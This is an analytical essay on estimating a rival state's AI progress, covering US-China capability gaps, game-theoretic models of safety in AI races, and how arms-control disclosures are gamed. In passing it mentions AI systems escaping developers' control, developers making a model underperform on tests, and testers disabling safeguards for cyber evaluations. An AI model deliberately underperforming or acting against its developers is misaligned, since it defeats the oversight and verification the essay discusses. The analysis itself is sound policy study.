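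Wohlstetter was challenging the theory that American overreaction drove the arms race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) writes that critics of American weapons programmes have argued since the early 1960s that other countries would stop building weapons if the United States did. But if Washington was underestimating Soviet forces, it could hardly have been racing against an exaggerated threat. According to a letter in Arms Control Association's *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019), he never called American spending insufficient in his articles.

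The New York Review of Books replied that the record showed "quite the reverse", with few cases in which the threat turned out greater than the worst case. The two sides probably used different standards, because the top of a range of likely outcomes is lower than a worst case. They also covered different years. Wohlstetter's forecasts came after the bomber and missile gaps, which a count starting in 1955 would include.

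The errors in the 51 forecasts Wohlstetter counted weren't all independent. An analyst who wrongly believed in 1965 that the Soviet Union would stop building early would also have been wrong about 1967, 1968 and 1969. Wohlstetter showed that analysts don't always overestimate a rival, but his count doesn't establish that they usually underestimate one.

Nuclear programmes show a similar mixture. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, catalogues American estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programmes and examines why they failed. It describes the record as uneven, with the United States overestimating the progress of some countries and underestimating that of others. Any such count depends on how one treats estimates with several dates. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so an agency that had given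 1950 as the earliest possible year and 1953 as the most probable was wrong by either one year or four.

More recently, officials underestimated how quickly North Korea would develop long-range missiles. Good Authority recounts a *New York Times* report that they told President Trump he would have at least four years to slow or stop North Korea's development of a missile that could hit an American city. North Korea tested its first ICBM in July 2017, within six months of his inauguration.

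Lists like the one in the table exaggerate how badly intelligence agencies do, because people remember the disasters. The table is better evidence of how large errors can get than of how often they happen. In August 1964 American analysts identified a Chinese nuclear test site from satellite photographs but thought a test unlikely before the end of the year. In late September the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said publicly that China might test a bomb soon, and it exploded its first on 16 October. The August estimate was off by a few months, and few people write about it.

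### How far behind is China?

People disagree about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, even though anyone can test the released models, which US officials could not do with Soviet missiles. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

Several groups measured the gap in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute studied the cyber skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The blogger scaling01 placed Kimi K3 on two indexes that each combine many tests in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). DeepSeek gave its own figure, quoted in the Council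 on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| 2026 | Source | Chinese models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| July | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months in cyber |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 months on one index, 5 on the other |
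| October | Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | Leading models | 2 to 3 months |
| November | House Homeland Security Committee | Leading models | No longer "safely six months" in cyber |
| November | Ahmed | Leading models | Could grow to 9 months |

The House entry comes from a report that the committee and the House Select Committee on China issued on 20 November 2026. The committees investigated why American companies use Chinese models, where those models come from and whether their makers copied American ones (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They did not measure the gap themselves. For cyber, they relied on an unnamed American developer, which reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits (programs that attack a software flaw) about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic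 had announced five months earlier.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and included some private ones so that developers could not train on the answers. On one of these, which involves rewriting software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. DeepSeek admitted in its paper to a lag of three to six months, longer than its chosen tests suggested.

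Gaps between models tend to look smallest when expressed as percentages. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), close to Bloomberg Intelligence's later figure of 3%. Such numbers can mislead because the same difference in ability produces a large gap on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks. CAISI estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, and on its scale GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's. If V4 solves a hard task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that V4 solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should manage 99.8%, a gap of less than three points.

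A model can also be close to the frontier in one skill and far behind in another. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a general index in July. That month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

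The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that the models wouldn't refuse any attack. A Chinese government laboratory that tested the public versions would run into those refusals and might conclude that the gap in cyber capabilities was smaller than it is.

Estimates of a rival's lag also depend on when they are made. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that put the United States six to 12 months ahead, until Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", which Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes. By mid-September, new American models had pushed K3 down to ninth place, ABC News'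 *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported. If Chinese developers released a major model every four months and each was two months behind on its first day, the lag would grow to six months before the next release, but someone who measured it only on release days would always get two months.

Even the same scores can give different estimates of a lag. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index, or four months. But the top score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month figure is shorter because the top score had risen unusually fast, which can make a large difference in ability look like a short delay.

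CAISI also compared the cost of V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The result is weak evidence about the frontier, because GPT-5.4 mini is far behind the best American models. scaling01 adds that test scores don't measure how much computing power a model needs, which would matter a great deal if the two countries were competing to run as many copies as possible.

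### Copied and unreleased models

Other parts of the US government had already made the same accusation of copying as the House report. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory in September that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and listed the American models each had targeted.

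Copying from American models should not lower an estimate of what Chinese models can do today, because an exploit works just as well if the model that wrote it learned from Claude. But copying does matter for forecasts. Suppose Chinese models are five months behind and would be eight months behind without copying. If American companies stopped the copying, the lag would start to grow towards eight months even if Chinese researchers worked as well as before.

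Nobody outside the companies knows how much copying has contributed to Chinese developers' progress. scaling01 noticed that they had progressed faster than American developers on one index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Copying could explain this, but so could catching up being easier than leading, or developers training their models for the tests that customers watch.

Unreleased models, by contrast, make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so measuring from announcements understates the lag by at least that much. scaling01 suspected in July that K3 looked so good mainly because American developers were holding back stronger models. K3's fall to ninth place within two months fits that explanation. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but outsiders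 know even less about those.

### Estimating a moving target

A government forecasting the strength of a rival's AI a year ahead has to predict the progress of the whole field as well as the gap, and even specialists have underestimated how fast the field moves. In November 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute cut this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat the revised trend. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. An agency using the older figure would have expected a rival's AI to handle tasks about half as long as it could, even if the agency had measured the rival's current models perfectly.

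Estimates of the gap can go out of date just as fast. In July scaling01 projected that the two fastest Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview's overall ability at the end of December. If the developer that the House committees cite is right, Z.ai had already matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by September. Building exploits is only one part of overall ability, but it is the part a rival government would worry about most.

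### Easier or harder than missiles?

The current strength of a rival's released models is much easier to estimate than the size of the Soviet missile force was. A laboratory can test a new model within days, whereas correcting the Air Force's forecast of 500 ICBMs took about four years and the invention of the spy satellite. The errors are also smaller. The lags in the table range from 1.5 to 9 months. At 14 points a year, that range equals about 9 points on Epoch AI's index, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

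A rival's unreleased models are probably harder to estimate than its missiles. In the 1970s, American analysts could count Soviet silos but misjudged the accuracy of the missiles inside, which photographs couldn't show. Counting a rival's chips similarly doesn't reveal its training methods. The analysts also had more time, since a silo photographed in 1970 was still there in 1975. By contrast, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released less than three years apart, differ by about 26 points on Epoch AI's index. At the recent pace, the best models improve by that much in under two years, about half the time it took to settle the missile gap.

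## What beliefs about a rival's progress do to safety in a race

A state that overestimates its rival's AI may rush its own, and a rushed system can cause a disaster that harms both countries even if they never fight. The disaster might be an accident, or a loss of control in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. Careful testing makes both less likely but uses time and people that could help win the race, and how much care a state gives up depends partly on how far along it thinks its rival is.

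### The danger of knowing more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of safety in an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

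Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its enmity, which runs from 0 to 1, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 |
|---|---|---|
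| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

When two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, each has an even chance of winning, and cutting safety raises that chance too little to justify the risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so disaster is most likely when both teams are weak.

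When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races. To overtake, the laggard has to cut its safety below the leader's by more than the leader's lead. This becomes worthwhile once the leader's safety exceeds its lead divided by the enmity, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

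Armstrong and colleagues use the phrase "the curse of too much information" for their finding that danger rises the more teams know. But when enmity is low and capabilities vary little, teams that know only their own capability can be the most dangerous.

### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best score always wins. They call capability minus safety a state's performance, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance:

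chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where e is about 2.718 and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and 88% if m is 10.

Suppose two equally capable states with an enmity of 1 both choose full safety. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, its expected payoff falls to 0.44 when m is 1 (0.8 times a 55% chance of winning) but rises to 0.70 when m is 10. In the second case, its rival then has reason to cut too, and both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.2, where each has an expected payoff of just 0.1.

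Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the laggard has little chance of catching up. States that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

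They expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high once they are improving a known one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed. The American project later went ahead with its first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But fear of Germany can't explain all the haste, because the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly losing the war.

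Nobody has measured m for AI. Leading developers mostly improve known methods with more compute, which suggests m is fairly high, but a surprising new algorithm could still change who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that if states knew exactly what capability superintelligence required, a confident frontrunner might be more willing to race. If they don't know, neither side can be sure of winning.

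The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But the United States continued its build-up after learning the truth in 1961, and building more missiles doesn't mean building them less safely.

### What lying would add

A state cannot lie about its capability in either model, so the effect of such lies has to be inferred. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. In the signalling games that Patell and Guest adapt from Fearon, a state's private information is about its intentions.

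The simplest case to extend is when m is so high that even the smallest lead in performance wins. The leader's safety is then its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and the laggard's safety is the leader's multiplied by 1 minus the enmity. Suppose enmity is 0.9, the victim believes the lie completely, and a liar that can win chooses the most safety that still lets it win.

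| Lie | True lead | Believed lead | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | Leader | 33% |
| Laggard pretends to be close | 0.6 | 0.2 | Leader | 78% |
| Leader hides its lead | 0.6 | 0.2 | Leader | 38% |
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leader | 78% |
| Leader pretends to be far ahead | 0.2 | 0.6 | Leader | 73% |
| Laggard pretends to be far behind | 0.2 | 0.6 | Laggard | 53% |

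A laggard that pretends to be close behind does the most harm. The leader still wins but is much more likely to cause a disaster, so the laggard's expected payoff falls from 0.07 to 0.02. A state would tell this lie only for some benefit outside the race, such as investment or better terms in a dispute. Those benefits are real, so the lie is a serious danger.

The laggard can raise its expected payoff from 0.02 to 0.47 by pretending to be further behind than it is, because the leader then slows down and the laggard can overtake it. Disaster also becomes less likely, because both states are more careful than they would be if both knew the race was close. But a leader that suspects this trick won't relax when a laggard says it is far behind, even if the laggard is telling the truth.

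In this model, a leader that pretends to be far ahead gains little, because it can raise its safety only from 0.22 to 0.27 and still win. The bluff could work better if it persuaded the laggard to drop out, but the model doesn't allow that. Bluffing could also backfire, because a state that thinks it is behind but still able to win may take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev's missile claims had that effect on Washington.

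Hiding a large lead slightly lowers the leader's own safety, from 0.67 to 0.62, because the laggard thinks it has a chance of winning and cuts corners on safety. The table probably understates the danger of hiding a lead, since it is calculated as if only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. In a real race, the laggard's rushed system could cause one too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues include risk from the loser's tests, both states also spend less on safety, because each controls a smaller part of the danger.

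### Deciding whether to accelerate

A state also has to guess what its rival intends to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets A, the second gets B, and each loses c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other reaches AGI first with probability x, which is below one half.

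Suppose A is $100, B is $20 and x is 30%. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points whatever its rival does, a gain worth $16. If c is $10, both accelerate and get $50 each, although they would have got $60 each if both had kept to the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c.

If c is $30, a country does better to stay at the baseline pace as long as its rival does. But if the rival accelerates, the country will suffer the $30 cost anyway, so it might as well accelerate too. It should stay cautious only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below about 47%. If c were $100, the limit would be 84%, so countries that agree AI is very dangerous can stay cautious even when they think a rival will probably accelerate.

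Near such a limit, a boast meant for voters could be enough to make a rival accelerate. Rendall and colleagues say that many Americans now believe the two countries are already racing. This belief could speed up American development even if it is false.

This result depends on the assumption that one country's haste creates the whole danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among their model's limitations. If a second country's acceleration added another $20 to the cost, the country in the $30 example would do better to stay cautious even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way, so their model leaves out secrets about capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker result, a "suicide region" in which both sides race even though each expects a net loss.

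### Restraint that a rival can't see

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if everyone else did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why that might not happen. In their model, each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. They suggest that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

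If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that the other will follow. If the news arrives slowly, a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival responds, so both may keep going until a disaster occurs.

Distrust can also lead two rational firms to race until disaster, if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still.

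A second model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), published in September as *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and firms can agree to develop AI no faster than that. But each firm's newest AI systems stay hidden until it deploys them. If safety research moves at half the top speed of development, a firm that secretly races during a six-week delay before deployment gains three weeks' worth of top-speed progress on its rival. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race however short the delay. When the risk is moderate, they keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. When it is high enough, they can keep to that pace however long the delay.

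Fudenberg and Koh therefore want firms to reveal their internal progress, while Emery-Xu and colleagues find that such openness can be dangerous. They disagree because they model different situations. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their level of safety once, so learning that the race is close only tempts them to lower it. When states can respond to each other over time, each can use the same information to make its restraint depend on its rival's. Two states with nearly equal AI might be safer not knowing how close they are if they have no agreement, but they would need to know in order to keep an agreement.

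### Would reaching AGI sooner be safer?

In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the years of uncertainty before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival. She says a faster race could shorten this period if governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and signs of how much compute each was using. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, making war through miscalculation less likely.

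Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed itself is dangerous. He notes that outside testing of new models had shrunk to days or weeks by 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Better procedures explain some of the change, but he doubts they explain all of it, because companies still released models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Under such a policy, a false belief about a competitor's safeguards could lead a company to weaken its own.

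Kreps warns that slower, more fragmented development could produce a patchwork of secret systems that fail in unpredictable ways. The volume's editors think the disagreement depends largely on whether competition makes governments less open. Competition probably does, since a state that reveals its progress may help its rival catch up. Reaching AGI wouldn't necessarily end the uncertainty, because rivals would still have to guess what the newest unreleased model could do.

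Kreps is also mainly concerned with war, and a policy that makes war less likely could make accidents more likely. If decisiveness rises as the race nears its end, the openness she wants would come when it is most dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and progress since then makes that look too long. If the uncertain period will already be short, there is less to gain by giving up safety to shorten it further.

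## How declarations and visits can be gamed

An agreement to slow an AI race works only if each state can tell what the other is doing, but a state that has promised to disclose its progress can still mislead. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing about sellers and buyers, separately described conditions under which this shouldn't happen, because anyone with evidence that others can check will choose to reveal it. States often don't meet those conditions.

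### When silence gives nothing away

Suppose a state's strength is equally likely to be worth $20, $40, $60 or $80 to it in a settlement, and the state can prove which. If every state stayed silent, a rival would offer the average, $50. The $60 and $80 states would do better to show their proof. The rival would then know that a silent state's strength was worth $20 or $40 and would offer $30, so the $40 state would show its proof too. Only the $20 state would stay silent, and the rival could infer its strength from its silence.

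This reasoning assumes that every state wants to look strong. Suppose half of them want to look weak, because they fear an attack or export controls, and the rival can't tell which half. The $60 and $80 states that want to look weak stay silent, and so do the $20 and $40 states that want to look strong. Silent states are again worth $50 on average, so the rival learns nothing from silence.

The problem is worse with AI because a state that wants to look weak can't prove an upper limit on its capability. In the example, all the states that want to look weak stay silent, and so do the two weaker kinds among those that want to look strong. The rival values each silent state at about $43, so a harmless $20 state that fears an attack can't show that it is harmless.

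States can also choose which facts to show. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, developers run a reliable test on 60% of models, and they publish only the reassuring results. Out of 100 models, 30 get a published result and 70 don't, and 50 of those 70 are dangerous. A rival that sees no result for a model should therefore put the chance that it is dangerous at 71%. The rival can't be certain, because the developer may have withheld a bad result or never run the test. If the rival knew that developers had tested every model, it could be certain that a model with no published result was dangerous.

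### Just under 13,000 troops

Russia's military exercises show how states game a disclosure rule. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a state must give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) explains that these rules cover only troops under a "single operational command". A government can therefore avoid them by splitting a large exercise into several small ones. Surprise readiness checks are exempt from advance notice.

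NATO (2017) compared the numbers Russia announced for its yearly exercises with outside estimates. The table adds later figures from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* and Taranov's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad-2025 Joint Military Exercise* (2025). Zapad ("West") is the exercise Russia holds with Belarus every four years.

| Exercise | Declared troops | Estimated troops |
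|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 (southern Russia) | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | 12,700 | 60,000 to 100,000 |
| Zapad 2021 | At most 12,800 | 200,000 |
| Allied Resolve, February 2022 | At most 9,000, including 2,500 Russians | 32,000 to 45,900 Russians |

The declared figure for 2021 covered only the part of the exercise in Belarus, while the estimate also includes the part in Russia. Declaring one part of an exercise as if it were the whole is one way to game a declaration. According to Russia's chief of staff, 20,000 troops took part on one day at a single Russian training ground that year.

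The estimates are uncertain too. For Zapad 2017, RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) added up the units likely to take part and reached 65,000 to 70,000, close to NATO's range, while Estonian intelligence estimated about 100,000. But the pattern is clear without an exact count. Russia declared 100,000 troops for a 2014 exercise in its far east, where the Vienna Document doesn't apply, but repeatedly declared just under 13,000 for exercises in the west and south, where it does. After the 2008 exercise that preceded the war in Georgia, a Russian general told a newspaper that the figures had been "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers.

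Russia also staged visits. In 2017 it invited military attachés to a tightly controlled visitors' day near St Petersburg and claimed that this was as good as the observation the Vienna Document requires. TASS's *Russia-Belarus Zapad 2025 joint strategic drills conclude* (2025) reported that guests from 55 countries watched the exercise at the Mulino training ground. The European Leadership Network argues that such visits build confidence only if observers see full-scale activity rather than short staged segments.

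The most serious case came in February 2022. On 10 February, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for details of the Allied Resolve exercise. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Russia's ambassador in Minsk said on television that the forces were below the notification limit and "therefore there is nothing to worry about". Two weeks later those forces invaded Ukraine. Taranov estimated their size from railway records, which show 638 passenger wagons arriving from Russia, each with room for 50 to 72 soldiers.

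By 2025 Russia was exaggerating its troop numbers. AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) reported that Belarus said 7,000 troops were taking part in its stage of Zapad, and that President Putin then appeared in uniform and said the whole exercise involved 100,000. Lithuania's intelligence service, VSD, put the true total at no more than 30,000, and judged in *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine* that Putin had very probably inflated the number for deterrence. The Polish institute PISM concluded the opposite in *Zapad 2025*, that Putin's figure proved the earlier ones had been too low. Russia wanted to look harmless before the exercise and strong during it, so an outsider couldn't correct its figures by always adjusting them in the same direction.

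### Forms that hardly anyone reads

A state can easily make a false declaration if nobody checks it. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. To make up for this, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly declarations, which now cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease.

No more than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members filed a return in any year before 2021, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, for which Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts and officials. The forms include a box for "Nothing to declare", and the convention has no staff to analyse the answers. Participation has since improved. An official told a United Nations (2025) meeting that a record 113 states filed in 2024, and that the number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35.

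About 65% of the returns filed by August 2025 were open only to other governments, and those governments seldom read them. In a survey of about 60 of the officials responsible for the returns, only 7% said they regularly read those of other countries, and 29% said they never did. So a state that filed a false return would run little risk of anyone noticing.

Missing returns are hard to interpret. Many of the officials who prepare returns have no legal power to demand information from other ministries, or have too little time before the April deadline. Because there are so many innocent reasons for not filing, a state with something to hide can skip its return without standing out.

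### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China took their first steps towards confidence-building measures for AI in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that it left out export controls on chips.

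During President Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details. In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

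Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An outsider would find that promise very hard to check, because a command post with a human in charge may look the same as one where the human approves whatever the software suggests.

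### Gaming the AI measures

The incident channel has the same weakness as the Vienna Document's thresholds, but nobody has published a threshold for it, so each government can decide for itself which incidents are serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also don't say who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

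Suppose reporting an incident would cost a state $20, because the report reveals what its models can do, and getting caught hiding one would cost $50. The state would report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 40%. A rival would therefore hear mostly about incidents that it was likely to discover anyway. Inspectors in Iraq similarly heard admissions mainly about things they could already prove. A state could also delay a truthful notice until it had finished its own investigation and removed anything embarrassing.

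Sharing best practices for testing is safer for both sides than sharing results, but it is less informative because a state can describe an excellent test that it doesn't use. If governments did share results, each could choose which tests to report and which model to run them on. A developer can also make a model score below its real ability. Pozniak and Sania point out that results also go out of date quickly, because developers update their models and test questions leak into training data.

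In a joint test, both sides can choose the questions, which makes it harder to report only flattering results. American and British government testers already work this way, but they are allies, and the Chinese model they tested together was public. If Washington and Beijing tested each other's unreleased models, the host would still pick the model and the date, so it could offer a model it planned to replace the following week. A joint test of cyber skills would also teach each side something about how the other might attack it.

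A declaration of computing power would go further than anything in the autumn's announcements, but a state could leave out chips that its companies rent abroad or that its armed forces own. If the rule covered only large training runs, a developer could stop just below the threshold, or count the stages of one model's training as separate runs, as Russia did with parts of a single military exercise. Even honest developers may fall below a threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ calculations, and DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of that.

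### What makes a disclosure believable

Independent evidence makes a false declaration risky. In 2022, Belarus and Russia could choose what to declare, but they couldn't move an army by rail without anyone seeing the trains. For chips, governments could compare a declaration with sales records, electricity use and satellite images, but this would catch only large lies. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips at Huawei's Horinger campus had such a wide range that a state could declare half the true number and still fall within it.

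Random selection prevents the host from showing only its best sites. Suppose a state declares 50 data centres, five of which are breaking an agreement, and inspectors visit ten. If the state picks the ten, they find nothing. If the inspectors pick at random, they have a 69% chance of visiting at least one of the five. (Sites that the state never declared are not in the draw, so inspectors still need independent evidence to find those.)

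If the sites are chosen at random, a rival can learn something from whether a state agrees to visits. Suppose a round of visits exposes secrets worth $5, being trusted is worth $30, and getting caught cheating costs $60. An honest state gains $25 by accepting random visits, while a cheat would lose about $37 on average and so refuses. If the state being visited picks the sites, an honest state and a cheat each gain $25 and accept, so the rival learns nothing from their agreement.

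Accepting random visits is a costly signal, because a lying state would lose more from them than an honest one. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, divides costly signals into four types and applies them to AI.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public promises to test models |
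| Sunk costs | At the start | Large testing facilities, licensing rules |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover them | Research into models that people can interpret |

Spending money doesn't prove much by itself, because a state that planned to cheat might willingly build a testing facility that it needed anyway to develop its own models. Ongoing chip accounting would be much riskier for that state. If each monthly check had a 5% chance of exposing cheating, the chance of exposure over two years would be 71%, while an honest state would face only the paperwork and some loss of secrecy.

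*Decoding Intentions* has three case studies, on military AI, on "democratic AI" that respects human rights, and on companies' releases of language models. In the case study on language models, Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product is an example of a costly signal, because the company gave up an early lead. The case study on democratic AI shows that a signal can hurt its sender more than intended. By tying AI to democratic values, the United States risks falling out with partners that don't share those values, and being accused of hypocrisy if it fails to live up to them.

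### Are weak measures worse than none?

One objection to measures that states can game is that they may do harm. A false declaration can reassure a victim or give an aggressor cover. Taranov describes the declared limits of the 2021 and 2022 exercises as part of a campaign to conceal the coming invasion. Weak measures may also replace better ones. CBW Events, which follows the biological weapons talks, reports that some governments consider voluntary transparency a distraction from proper verification. Others see it as a way to test ideas for verification.

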